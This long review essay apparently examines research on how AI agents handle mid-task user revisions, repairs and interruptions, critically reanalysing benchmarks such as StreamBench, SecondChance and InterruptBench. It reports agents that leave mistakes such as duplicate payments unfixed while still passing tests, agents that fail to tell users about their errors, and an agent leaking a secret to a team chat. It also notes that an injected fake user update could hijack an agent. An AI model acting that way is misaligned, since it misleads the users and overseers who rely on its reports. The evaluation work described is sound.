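The theory's central claim is that an agent's flexibility depends on how much of its work is reversible. If a revision conflicts with a K action, the agent must do extra work to compensate for it, and if it conflicts with an X action, the agent can't fully satisfy the revised request. Zhai and colleagues present this as a proposition with a proof, but the proof only restates the definitions, since class X is defined as the actions that nothing can compensate for. The proposition is still a useful reminder that a better model can't unsend an email. It doesn't establish how many of an agent's actions fall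 into each class, or how often revisions conflict with them.

Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task T:

ρ(T) = (number of I and R tools) / (number of all tools available).

From this they derive the corollary that, in a run of n actions, the expected number with unavoidable repair costs is at least (1 − ρ) × n. This doesn't follow, because ρ is a proportion of the tools an agent has, not of the actions it takes. Suppose the dinner agent has ten tools, four of which send messages or spend money, so ρ is 0.6. In a run of 50 actions, the corollary predicts at least 20 with unavoidable repair costs. But if the agent searches 45 times and sends five emails, only five actions have them.

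The paper's worked example contradicts the corollary. In that run, ρ was 0.25 and the agent had taken nine actions when the user switched from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. The corollary predicts at least 6.75 costly actions, but there was only one. Counting the actions the agent is likely to take would give a better measure, though a developer couldn't know the exact count in advance.

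### How far back to go

When a revision arrives, the agent has to choose how far to rewind its context, which actions to repair, and how to continue. Suppose it keeps everything up to step k and discards the rest. Zhai and colleagues define the adaptation cost of that choice as

cost(k) = C_comp(k) + C_waste(k),

where C_comp is the cost of repairing the discarded actions and C_waste is the cost of the work thrown away.

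Their rule is to rewind to just before the earliest K or X action that conflicts with the revised request. If that action is step i, the agent keeps the first i − 1 steps. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The steps that the agent keeps are compatible with the revised request if, and only if, every K and X action among them is.
- Rewinding further never makes the repairs cheaper.
- Rewinding further never wastes less work.

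The first assumption means the agent can't keep step i, so k can be at most i − 1. The other two mean the cost stays the same or rises as k gets smaller, so the largest allowed value, i − 1, has the lowest cost.

Suppose the dinner agent has done the following when the host asks for a barbecue:

```
1. search for restaurants              I
2. draft an Italian plan               R
3. email the plan to the team          K   conflicts
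4. email the team about allergies      K   still useful
5. put the restaurant in the calendar  R   conflicts
6. book a table for twelve             K   conflicts
```

The Revision Absorber would proceed as follows:

1. It goes through the K and X actions in order and asks a language model whether each one still fits the request. It stops at the first that doesn't, which is step 3.
2. It repairs every R and K action from step 3 onwards. It sends the team a correction, withdraws the question about allergies, deletes the calendar entry and cancels the table.
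3. It deletes steps 3 to 6 from the context and makes a new plan from step 2, using the revised request and the repaired state of the world.

The algorithm has withdrawn the allergy question, although its answers would have been just as useful for a barbecue. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares only choices that discard everything after a single point. If each repair and each discarded step counts as 1, rewinding to step 2 totals 4 + 4 = 8, and starting again from nothing totals 5 + 6 = 11. But repairing only steps 3, 5 and 6 and keeping the allergy question would total 3 + 3 = 6.

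To repair selectively, the program must track which actions depended on which decisions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running over long periods, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. The table booking and the calendar entry would then be linked to the choice of an Italian restaurant, but the allergy question wouldn't. Few systems are close to this, and only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back.

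The first assumption causes a different problem. The draft in step 2 still describes an Italian dinner because the algorithm doesn't check R actions before the rewind point. When the model plans again, it may notice the old draft and correct it, or it may copy from it.

The published pseudocode repairs the earliest action first, which can cause problems when later actions depend on it. If the agent had booked a table and then added a set menu to the booking, cancelling the booking first could leave it trying to remove a menu from a booking that no longer exists. Systems based on sagas normally undo the latest action first, so that they reverse whatever depends on an action before the action itself.

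### StreamBench

Zhai and colleagues tested the algorithm on their own benchmark, StreamBench, which is unrelated to *StreamBench* (2024), a benchmark that measures whether agents improve with feedback. Their benchmark has three scenarios of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging a trip, and writing and publishing a report. The tools and the user are simulated. During each run, the user adds, tightens, replaces or cancels a requirement, or changes the order of priorities.

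The main experiment tested seven policies with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, running each policy 144 times for a total of 1,008 runs. A second copy of DeepSeek scored the results from 1 to 5 by comparing the revised request with the emails, bookings and payments the agent had made. The table shows six of the policies. "Wasted actions" are those the agent took before the revision and then discarded, and "repairs" are the actions that undid or made up for earlier ones.

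| What the agent did with the revision | Quality | Wasted actions | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 |
| Used the Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Used a policy modelled on LangGraph's interrupts | 2.90 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Added it to the request and carried on | 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignored it | 1.99 | 0 | 0 |

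The Revision Absorber did about as well as a full restart, threw away far less work, and made far fewer repairs. The people affected by the agent's actions would probably care about the number of repairs, since a repair may mean another email to the whole team. But the Revision Absorber used more tokens, averaging 136,800 per run compared with 116,600 for a full restart, probably because it keeps its earlier history, which the model has to reread at every step. The policy that simply added the revision also kept its history, and it used 137,000.

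The figure of 0.78 wasted actions depends heavily on the benchmark's design. The first hard-to-undo action was planned for step nine, and the revision always arrived immediately afterwards and was designed to contradict that action. The algorithm therefore had one action to discard, however long the task. In a separate simulation without a real model, Zhai and colleagues varied when the revision arrived. When it came after all the K and X actions, the Revision Absorber wasted 2.10 actions and a full restart wasted 7.67. That is still a clear reduction, but less than fourfold, compared with almost fifteenfold in the main experiment.

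It is also hard to reconstruct how Zhai and colleagues counted the actions wasted by a full restart. In their worked barbecue example, they report 17 wasted actions, although only nine steps came before the revision.

The Revision Absorber's lead of 0.17 over the LangGraph-style policy is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. There is also little reason to expect a difference. The LangGraph-style policy rewinds to the first K action and the Revision Absorber to the first conflicting K action, which are the same place if every revision contradicts the first K action. Zhai and colleagues attribute the lead to unnecessary rewinds by the LangGraph-style policy, but those should have made it waste more actions than the Revision Absorber, and it wasted slightly fewer.

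The comparison with simply adding the revision to the request matters most in practice, because that is what happens when a user steers an ordinary agent. The model reads "barbecue instead" and may send a correction without being told to. The published results for this comparison conflict. The table shows quality at each reversibility ratio.

| Ratio ρ | Revision Absorber | Revision added to the request |
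|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 0.75 | 3.06 | 2.78 |
| 0.50 | 2.84 | 2.96 |
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 2.92 |

By these figures, adding the revision did as well or better at three of the four ratios. But the figures average 3.09, while the overall score for that policy was 2.78, the lowest of the four policies. With equal numbers of runs at each ratio, both can't be right. The breakdowns by scenario and by type of revision average close to 2.78, so the mistake is probably in the figures by ratio. If so, the algorithm's lead is about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. If the figures by ratio are correct, the lead is close to zero.

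Most of that lead came from revisions that tightened a requirement, such as a new limit on the budget, where the Revision Absorber scored 2.72 and adding the revision scored 1.92. When the user only asked for something extra, the two were level. This makes sense, since an addition such as inviting the marketing team as well doesn't require the agent to undo anything.

The results were worse on Claude Haiku 4.5, with 60 runs per policy. The Revision Absorber scored 2.07, and ignoring the user scored 2.08. A full restart scored 2.48, about 2.2 standard errors better than the Revision Absorber, so the claim that the two are equally good doesn't hold for that model. Zhai and colleagues say the Revision Absorber needs a model that can plan coherently after a repair. Newer models may well be better at this, but nobody has published StreamBench results for them.

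### Repairs from a log

To cancel a booking, an agent needs the right tool and the booking's reference number. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for LangGraph and similar frameworks that supplies both without relying on the agent's memory. The developer pairs each tool with its opposite, such as `book_flight` with `cancel_flight`, and RAC logs every call and its result. If a tool fails, RAC tries again, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes back through the log and runs the opposite tools, undoing dependent actions first. It then adds a summary of these events to the agent's context.

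If the developer hasn't declared a pair, RAC asks a language model to find one. If the model can't, RAC assumes the tool has no side effects. This is the wrong default for a tool that sends emails, because the rollback would skip the email and still look complete. It would be safer to assume an unpaired tool is irreversible until the developer says otherwise.

In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the researchers made the third booking fail. The agent was then supposed to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC did this in two of three attempts, while ordinary LangGraph agents never did. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every system, including RAC, failed all three times. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems. RAC also had a language model choose the pairs in this test, so we don't know how much better it would do with pairs declared by hand.

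RAC starts a rollback when something fails. If a user no longer wants a restaurant booking, nothing has failed, so a developer would have to trigger the rollback from the user's message and specify which actions RAC should reverse. The log would be just as useful in this case.

More than one repair is often acceptable. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that repairs differ in speed, thoroughness and the further trouble they cause. The dinner agent could tell the team straight away that the Italian is off, which would stop people from arranging lifts to the wrong place, or it could wait until it has found a barbecue pitch and spare them an extra email. Unless the matter is urgent, the agent could reasonably ask the host which to do.

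### When the agent doesn't know whether it acted

A log shows what the agent tried to do, which may differ from what happened. For example, if the connection drops just after a restaurant accepts a booking, the agent sees an error even though the table is booked.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 office workflows, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer, each with and without a lost confirmation. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Among the workflows they could complete normally, they succeeded only 46.7% of the time when the confirmation was lost. When the program simply retried, it duplicated the action in 53.3% of runs. Keeping a local log reduced this only to 51.7%, because the log couldn't show whether the other side had carried out the request.

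Idempotency keys prevented all duplicates on the three services that recognised them, and every run recovered. But keys only work if the service checks them. Six of the 12 services neither recognised the keys nor blocked repeats otherwise, so even with keys, 45.4% of all runs ended with a duplicate. The main study used two small Llama models, but Sah and colleagues report the same gap between normal and faulty runs with larger commercial models. Size probably matters little here, because a larger model can't see a lost confirmation either. It can look up the booking before trying again, if the service has a tool for that.

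The same applies to repairs. Cancelling a table twice does no harm, but refunding a guest twice does.

### How good are models at repairing their own mistakes?

The Revision Absorber depends on a model to recognise which earlier actions are now wrong. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested a closely related skill. They collected 129 real mistakes from agents' runs, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line, and restored each situation to the point just after the mistake. Twelve models then carried on from there, given either no help, a notice that something had gone wrong, the location of the mistake, or a plan for repairing it. A recovery counted as complete only if the agent fixed the mistake, did no other damage and finished the task. In tasks with a simulated user, the agent also had to tell the user what had happened.

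The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered from the mistake in 16% of cases without help and 27% with a plan. Some mistakes had no known fix. Excluding those and a set of tasks it didn't attempt, it recovered from 54% with a plan. For most models, being told there was a mistake, or even where it was, made almost no difference. Across all models, 2% of runs fixed the mistake in each of those conditions, compared with 11% with a plan.

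A user who writes "barbecue instead" gives the agent something like a notice. The user states what they want now, but not which of the agent's actions conflict with it. This may be easier to handle than the mistakes in SecondChance, because those were silent and mostly inherited from another model's run. The low scores still suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on the model alone to work out the repairs. A list of earlier actions with a known way to reverse each one, as in RAC's log, is close to the plan that helped most.

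Repairs also need checking afterwards. In one group of tasks, 84 runs with a plan fixed the mistake at some point, but 13 of them later undid the fix. In another group, 84 runs passed the benchmark's ordinary test, but 40 of them still contained the original mistake, in some cases a duplicate payment. Finishing the new task is therefore weak evidence that the agent has fixed mistakes left over from the old one.

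The agent may not tell the user about any of this. In the customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the simulated user about the mistake in 74% of its runs without a plan, and no other model did in more than 6%. An agent that can't repair something can still tell the host, who may be able to ring the restaurant. Agents that click around a screen seem to have similar trouble recovering from mistakes. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that they rarely try to return to an earlier state unaided and aren't good at it when they do.

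### Holding back actions that can't be undone

Repairs are unreliable, so it helps to need fewer of them. For example, a program can hold an agent's email in an outbox before sending it, and delete it if the user changes their mind in the meantime.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats actions differently depending on whether it can reverse them. A travel-booking agent that uses Atomix reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, because it can cancel them, possibly for a fee, but Atomix holds back the confirmation email, which can't be unsent. If the flight falls through, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

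The researchers tested this in 500 runs where an email waiting to be sent became invalid, for example because a tool failed or information was outdated. Each method also had to deliver 500 valid emails, and all of them did.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Act at once and compensate later, as in a saga | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and run again | 200 |
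| Atomix, with the email wrongly labelled | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Two other methods that held the email back also sent none, so the delay explains the result, not anything specific to Atomix. The result with the wrong label shows how much depends on the developer's classification. The failures were artificial, and none involved a user changing their mind.

Atomix leaves the developer to check whether a waiting action still makes sense. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds that check in. It makes reversible changes in a separate copy of the files and collects outgoing actions in an outbox. Before releasing anything, it compares the whole batch with the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the organisation's policy as they stand at that moment. If the host has asked for a barbecue, the Italian proposal should fail the check.

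Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on security problems, such as an agent that summarises a log and posts a secret from it in a team chat. Cordon stopped all 45 violations before they took effect, while their versions of existing defences stopped 14. It is unclear whether Cordon would detect a changed plan as reliably, and it can do so only if the program has passed on the user's message in time.

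Waiting has drawbacks. The agent can't use the team's replies to an email it hasn't sent, and circumstances can change in the meantime, as they can during a wait for approval. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that some changes are harmless. A restaurant that has updated its menu is still a good place to book, but one that has closed for a private party isn't. A program that only checks whether something has changed can't distinguish between these cases.

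### Which actions deserve a pause?

The theory and the experiments support the rule that an agent should do read-only and reversible work without asking, put off steps that are hard to undo until it has finished the work that doesn't depend on them, and pause for the user before any step it can't undo. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly requires companies to explicitly authorise any action that has no compensating action.

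For the dinner, this means the agent searches, compares menus and drafts the plan before it emails anyone. It then sends the proposal, and pays the deposit last. If the host thinks of the barbecue during the first half hour, the agent has nothing to repair.

The results from SecondChance support pausing before a step, not just after it. In 30 of the runs, Dokme and colleagues checked whether the mistake could still be fixed at each later point. In 14, it could still be fixed at the end. In nine, they could identify exactly when repair became impossible, and it was always at the mistaken action itself, so a user who reviewed the work one step later would have been too late.

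How long to postpone a step depends on what the delay might save. Let q be the chance that the user changes their mind during the delay, c the extra cost of repairing the action afterwards, and w the cost of waiting. Postponing is worthwhile when

q × c > w.

Suppose the deposit is £120 and non-refundable, and there is a 5% chance that the host will change their mind in the next hour. Waiting an hour then saves £6 on average. If there is a 2% chance that someone else takes the table, and finding another would cost the host £50 worth of trouble, waiting costs £1 on average and the agent should wait. If the restaurant is popular and that chance is 20%, waiting costs £10 and the agent should ask the host straight away. A free hold would let the agent keep the table and put off the payment.

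The four classes are a rough guide to where the pauses belong, because they leave out the size of the harm. A non-refundable £2 bus ticket is in class X, and an email to 10,000 customers is in class K because the company can send a correction, but most companies would rather have the pause before the email. Horvitz's rule also supports this. Pausing only before actions that are irreversible or risk a large mistake should also limit approval fatigue. Anthropic estimates that irreversible actions are rare, so most agents would need few pauses for those, plus a few more for large mistakes that they could technically correct.

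Developers can also change the tools. Zhai and colleagues suggest adding a way to cancel wherever a service lacks one and making actions reversible by default. For example, a delete tool could move files to a recycling bin, and a booking tool could default to restaurants that allow free cancellation.

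## How well do today's models adapt when interrupted?

Good tools and well-placed pauses limit what an agent can do before the user's message arrives. The model then has to work out what the message changes and act on it. StreamBench mainly compared ways of handling a revision, but four other tests from 2026 look more closely at the models. In these tests, models could use a message that arrived mid-task, but they still failed often. Only one of the four separates the effect of the interruption from the difficulty of the task.

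### A message 60% of the way through

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, present InterruptBench, a set of 165 web tasks. The tasks come from WebArena, the benchmark that CowPilot's first trial used, and involve a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, the shop's management pages and a map. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a flawed first request and a later message that puts it right. The message can do this in three ways:

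- An addition supplies a detail that the first request left out.
- A revision corrects a detail that was wrong.
- A retraction drops a condition that the user didn't need.

The first request and the message together mean the same as the original task, so the researchers can score the result against the original answer. They also checked by hand that each message was necessary.

The test then runs as follows:

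1. The agent carries out the first request to the end, and the program counts its actions.
2. The program replays the run and stops at 60% of that length. If the first run took ten actions, it stops after six.
3. It adds the user's message and lets the agent continue from there.

The main measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes within k actions of receiving the message:

SR(k) = (number of tasks with τ ≤ k) / N,

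where τ is the number of actions between the message and success, and N is 165.

In one task, the agent has to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It enters a starting point in the city centre and requests a route. The user then adds that the trip should start from Randyland, a local museum. To succeed, the agent must change the starting point and recalculate both routes before answering. It may fail by acknowledging the message but leaving the old starting point in the form, so that it reports times for the wrong journey.

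With additions, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions of the message and 55% within thirty. Sonnet 4.5 reached about 40% and 44%, and Haiku 4.5 about 33% and 38%. Completion rates for all six models rose quickly and flattened after about ten actions, so an agent that hadn't adapted by then rarely did so later.

Each pair of numbers in the table gives the final success rate for runs in which the agent never received the message, then for runs in which it did.

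| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

The models clearly used the messages. A revision contradicts the first request, so an agent that ignores it should almost always fail. Opus's success rate rose from 2% without the revision to 54% with it. Retractions are a weaker test of adaptation. Opus completed 50 of the 165 retraction tasks without being told that the user had dropped a condition, so the message was less necessary in those tasks than the researchers intended.

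### Was the interruption the problem?

Opus still failed almost half the tasks, but we can't tell how many of those failures the interruptions caused. Zou and colleagues report no runs in which the agent had the full, correct request from the start, and their uninterrupted runs use only the flawed request.

Let b be the success rate without the message, s the rate with the message partway through, and a the rate with the full request at the start. Then

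- s − b is the benefit of receiving the message, and
- a − s is the cost of receiving it late.

InterruptBench measures the benefit of an interruption, which is about 42 percentage points for Opus on additions. It can't measure how much being interrupted lowers the success rate, because it lacks the rate for the same tasks when Opus has the full request from the start. If that rate were 55%, the interruption would have made no difference, but if it were 80%, the interruption would have lowered Opus's success rate by 25 points.

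Each model's success rates were similar for all three types of message, such as 55%, 54% and 52% for Opus. The tasks themselves may therefore account for much of the failure. All three types lead back to the same 165 original tasks, so we would expect similar rates if success depended mostly on whether the model could do the task at all. But we would also expect them if each type of interruption did about the same damage. The researchers already have the original requests, and running them from the start would settle the question.

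The timing results are also inconclusive. Zou and colleagues sent the message 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through the original run, and concluded that large models do best with late messages while smaller ones do worse. Opus's success rate rose from 47% with the earliest message to 57% with the latest, but Sonnet's fell from 47% to 42%. The results for smaller models aren't reliable, because the published table lists identical figures for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four positions, and for Mistral and Qwen at the last one.

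The program inserts the message between two actions, and nothing else happens on the website while the agent responds. The test therefore leaves out messages that arrive during a slow tool call, and prices or table availability that change before the agent has finished adapting. Zou and colleagues describe their interruptions as informational, meaning that they don't invalidate the agent's earlier progress. Such interruptions are easier to handle than a change of plan after the dinner invitations have gone out.

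### The cost of adapting

Zou and colleagues also compared the length of interrupted and uninterrupted runs. With additions, the average number of actions hardly changed, from one fewer for Opus to 0.8 more for Sonnet. The amount of text changed more. Opus wrote 8% more tokens than in its uninterrupted runs, Sonnet 22% more and Haiku 44% more. Most of the extra text came from tasks that the model failed both with and without the message. On those, Haiku wrote about 2,600 more tokens per task.

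These figures probably understate how many actions an interruption adds. In the retraction test, an uninterrupted Opus run averaged 20.2 actions, so the message arrived after about 12. The paper reports an average of 12.1 actions for interrupted runs. If that covered the whole run, the agent would have had almost no time to respond, so the count seems to start at the message. If the addition test counts actions the same way, an interrupted Opus run took about 6.7 + 10.1 ≈ 17 actions in total, compared with 11 for an uninterrupted one.

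Where the action count starts also affects a more important conclusion, that models build on their earlier work after an interruption. When a model succeeded both with and without the message, it used only slightly fewer actions in the interrupted run, which Zou and colleagues take as a sign that it was building on that work. But if the count starts at the message, the agent needed nearly as many actions after it as a whole run normally takes, which looks more like starting again.

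### Several changes in a row

In another experiment, the first request had several flaws, and the user fixed them with up to three messages of different types.

| Model | No messages | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 21% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 15% | 33% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 19% | 33% | 39% |
| Qwen3 | 4% | 12% | 19% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5% | 12% | 21% | 21% |
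| Mistral Large 3 | 3% | 12% | 13% | 14% |

These results don't show that interrupting an agent more often makes it better, because each message also brought the agent closer to the full request. An agent that had received only one message was still working from a request with mistakes in it. Zou and colleagues point to DeepSeek as a model that got worse after the third message, but the drop was only from 35 tasks to 34.

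It is fairer to compare the three messages with the single message in the earlier test, because both leave the agent with a complete request. Sonnet and Haiku did about as well with three messages as with one. Opus fell from 52–55% to 42%, and DeepSeek and Mistral also did worse. Some models may therefore lose track when corrections arrive one at a time, although the first requests also differed between the two tests. A user who notices several mistakes at once might do better to correct them all in one message.

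### Interrupting a model while it reasons

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that InterruptBench lacks. Its tests interrupted open models during the reasoning they write before answering maths and programming problems. The main tests used Qwen3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Magistral Small, and further tests used larger models.

For each problem, the researchers let the model reason to the end and recorded the full text. They then cut the text at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue. They interrupted in one of three ways, by ending the reasoning and demanding an answer, by asking the model to hurry, or by changing the problem.

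To test how models handle changes, the researchers altered each original problem and wrote an update that changed it back. For example, a problem about an 8 × 8 grid became one about an 18 × 18 grid, and the update said that the grid should be 8 × 8. The model's accuracy on the original problem shows how well it does with the right information from the start. To check that the models weren't just remembering the original answers, the researchers also gave them the altered problems without the updates. Almost none of the models' answers matched those of the original problems.

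Accuracy fell by up to 60% when an update came late in the reasoning, and the later it came, the harder it was for the models to recover. The models could often solve the same problem when given the correct version from the start, so most of this loss must come from the interruption. *EchoChain* (2026) finds a similar effect in voice models when a user interrupts them while they are speaking. No model passed more than half of the 200 conversations, and a version of the test without interruptions showed that the interruptions caused a substantial share of the failures.

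Wu and colleagues describe three ways the models failed, one for each kind of interruption. Each failure's name refers to a pattern in the text, though it sounds like a human reaction.

When an interruption forces a model to stop reasoning and answer, it may continue reasoning inside the answer, which is called **reasoning leakage**. One task was to write a program that decides, for each road on a map, whether closing it would lengthen the shortest route. After the interruption, the model wrote the program but filled it with dozens of comments still trying to work out the right rule, including "So I'm stuck again." Early interruptions made some answers up to ten times longer than usual, so a user who presses "answer now" may wait much longer than expected.

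When the user asks the model to hurry, it may panic, stopping its reasoning almost at once and giving a wrong answer. A response counts as panic if the model uses less than 1% of its remaining space for further reasoning. One problem asked for the probability that a player had won a lottery's grand prize, given that they had won some prize. GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of the possible draws win a prize and only one wins the grand prize, so the answer was 1/115. When told to hurry, it wrote the right fractions but simplified them to 1/105. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, GPT-OSS 20B panicked in about 30% of runs when the request came 30% of the way through, but in only 5% when it came at 90%. The larger GPT-OSS 120B panicked more often, in 52.8% of cases compared with 30.7% for the 20B version.

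In errors labelled **self-doubt**, the model questions a change the user has made to the problem and may go on with the old version. In one problem, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to y, and the user then corrects the lowest score to 1. The model noticed the correction but kept going back to the original wording and questioning which was right. Self-doubt appeared in roughly 80% of the errors that followed an update at the 30% point. Another language model labelled the errors and agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 50.

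### What a reassuring sentence can fix

To try to reduce self-doubt, the researchers added a few sentences after the update in the model's own voice, saying that it had verified that the update came from the user and that it needed to change its reasoning. The model then continued from that text as if it had written it.

This removed the loss of accuracy on the two easier sets of maths problems. It only partly reduced the loss on AIME and on programming problems, and Qwen3 remained especially unreliable at programming. It also helped small models less, and Qwen3 1.7B still lost up to 75% of its original accuracy on some easy problems. A paraphrase worked about as well as the original wording.

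With the added sentences, adapting usually took less reasoning than starting again. If an update arrives after a fraction X of the reasoning, a restart takes 1 + X times the original amount because the first part is wasted, so an update at 90% brings the total to 190%. On programming problems, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110%, and its accuracy stayed about the same whenever the update arrived.

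The remedy has limits outside the laboratory. The developer must be able to write into the model's reasoning, which providers of closed models generally don't allow. The program must also confirm that the user sent an update before telling the model it is verified. Otherwise, a fake "update from the user" on a web page the agent reads could be presented as verified, which would make the agent easier to hijack.

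Most developers can send the update as an ordinary new message from the user. Wu and colleagues found that this did slightly worse than the guided version, but better than inserting the update into the reasoning without explanation. A new message is closer to how Claude Code and Codex deliver updates, so the worst losses in the study probably exaggerate the problem for their users. Those losses matter more for systems such as AsyncLLM, which let new information reach a model while it is reasoning.

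The researchers couldn't interrupt closed models directly, so they turned off GPT-5.4 Mini's hidden reasoning and asked it to write its reasoning as part of the answer. All three failures appeared, but the model was much weaker in this mode, so the result provides little evidence about how it normally behaves. The study also used single problems with no tools, so the models never had to undo anything they had done before an interruption.

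### Corrections, interruptions and questions

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *DeskCraft*, tested agents that operate ordinary desktop programs, including a spreadsheet, a video editor and the 3D program Blender. Of the 538 tasks, 386 come with a complete instruction, and 152 are interactive. In an interactive task, a language model plays the user and sends a new message at one of three moments:

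- after the agent has taken a set number of steps,
- when the agent asks a question, or
- when the agent says that it has finished.

A script sets what each message must contain, so the test is similar for every agent. The score depends only on the final state of the files and programs.

GPT-5.4 completed 31.6% of the standard tasks and 27.6% of the interactive ones, while Kimi K2.6 completed 33.8% and 25.7%. The researchers built the interactive tasks from the two harder levels of the standard set, so these gaps don't show that talking to a user made the agents worse. GPT-5.4's interactive score falls between its standard scores at those two levels, which were 40.7% at the middle level and 9.5% at the hardest.

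Both models did best when the user corrected an existing result, for instance by saying what was wrong with a finished slide, and worse when the user interrupted in the middle of the work. Wang and colleagues suggest that a correction needs only a local edit, whereas an interruption requires the agent to keep track of what it has done and make a new plan. That would also explain why users of coding agents mostly wait and correct the finished work. But there were only 17 correction tasks and 21 interruption tasks, so a single task changes the success rate by about six percentage points for corrections and five for interruptions. The tasks also differed in content, so the interruption tasks may simply have been harder.

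The agents did worst on the 32 tasks that required them to ask the user a question. They had a tool for asking, and Kimi's instructions told it to use the tool if a request was ambiguous or incomplete, but the agents still tended to guess and carry on. The user gives the missing detail only when asked, so an agent that doesn't ask is unlikely to succeed.

In the dinner example, the agent would probably handle "make the heading bigger" better than "barbecue instead", and might never ask which of the two Sams is coming. An interrupt at a fixed point lets a person give permission, but it doesn't help the agent notice that it lacks a fact. Training could be part of the problem. Zou and colleagues mention two earlier methods, CollabLLM and ReHAC, that train models to ask clarifying questions or to choose good moments for a person to step in. Those methods teach a model when to seek help, which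 is a different skill from handling a message it didn't ask for.

### When the goal itself changes

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of cooperation between people and agents, with 397 tasks in customer service, programming, research and bargaining. In 18 of them, the user's goal changes along the way. A language model plays the user here too.

The researchers looked at tasks that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had failed when it worked alone. They then let a simulated user take part in different ways and counted how many of the failed tasks the agent now completed. For changing goals, the results were:

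| What the user could do | Failed tasks recovered |
|---|---|
| Answer questions | 22% |
| Comment on the agent's work | 33% |
| Approve, block or take over actions | 11% |
| All three | 44% |

This ranking is plausible. A user who can only approve or block the next action can stop a booking at the Italian restaurant, but has no good way to explain the barbecue, which a comment can do. Of the six types of problem, changing goals was also the only one where having all three options worked best.

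However, the sample is tiny. All four percentages are multiples of one ninth, and at most 18 tasks could have failed in the first place, so the percentages must describe either nine or 18 tasks. "All three" therefore beat comments alone by only one or two tasks, which is too small a difference to design a product around.

Another HAS-Bench result rests on more data. On 145 programming and research tasks, HAS-Bench compared a user who only responds to the agent with one who also volunteers information at a fixed moment. When the user volunteered information, the agent completed 27 tasks it had otherwise failed, but failed 13 it had otherwise completed. In programming the split was 19 to 6, and a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time if volunteering made no difference. In research it was 8 to 7, which is no evidence of a benefit. The paper's review of the tasks that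 went wrong attributes the failures to messages that came too early, or that repeated or distracted from what the agent was doing. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation between runs, but a helpful message at the wrong moment still seems able to do harm.

Whether an agent benefits from a user taking part depends on the model. GPT-4.1's success rate on research tasks rose from 13.3% to 66.7% with a user involved. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B improved very little in any field, even where the user contributed a large share of the steps.

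### Four tests of four different skills

| Test | When the message arrives | What counts as success | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterruptBench | Between two actions on a website | The result fits the corrected request | The same task without the message |
| The reasoning study | In the middle of the model's reasoning | The answer fits the corrected problem | The correct problem from the start |
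| DeskCraft | After a set number of steps, a question or a finished result | The files and programs end in the right state | Other tasks with a complete instruction |
| HAS-Bench | During a conversation with a simulated user | The agent completes a task it had failed alone | The agent working alone |

The studies measure different things, so averaging their results or ranking models across them would be a mistake. InterruptBench shows that agents use new information, while the reasoning study shows that late information can reduce accuracy. DeskCraft suggests that the kind of message matters, and HAS-Bench is mostly about which form of help is worth having.

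In all four, researchers or language models prepared the messages, so they were clearer than many messages from real users. Each InterruptBench message is designed to be essential and accurate. Real users send half-formed thoughts, contradict themselves, or ask for something and then do it themselves. Agents can also mishandle several messages at once, as Co-Gym's agents sometimes did.

None of the four separately measures the problems an agent leaves behind. As in SecondChance, an agent could pass with its original mistake uncorrected, for example by arranging the barbecue without telling the twelve people who still expect Italian food.

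### Newer models and training for interruptions

All the models in these tests have successors, and some are several generations old. Opus 4.5 dates from 2025, and GPT-5.4 came before the GPT-6 models. Newer agents complete much longer tasks, so they would probably score higher on InterruptBench even if they were no better at handling interruptions. The missing comparison with a full request matters more as models improve, because higher scores could come entirely from being better at using websites.

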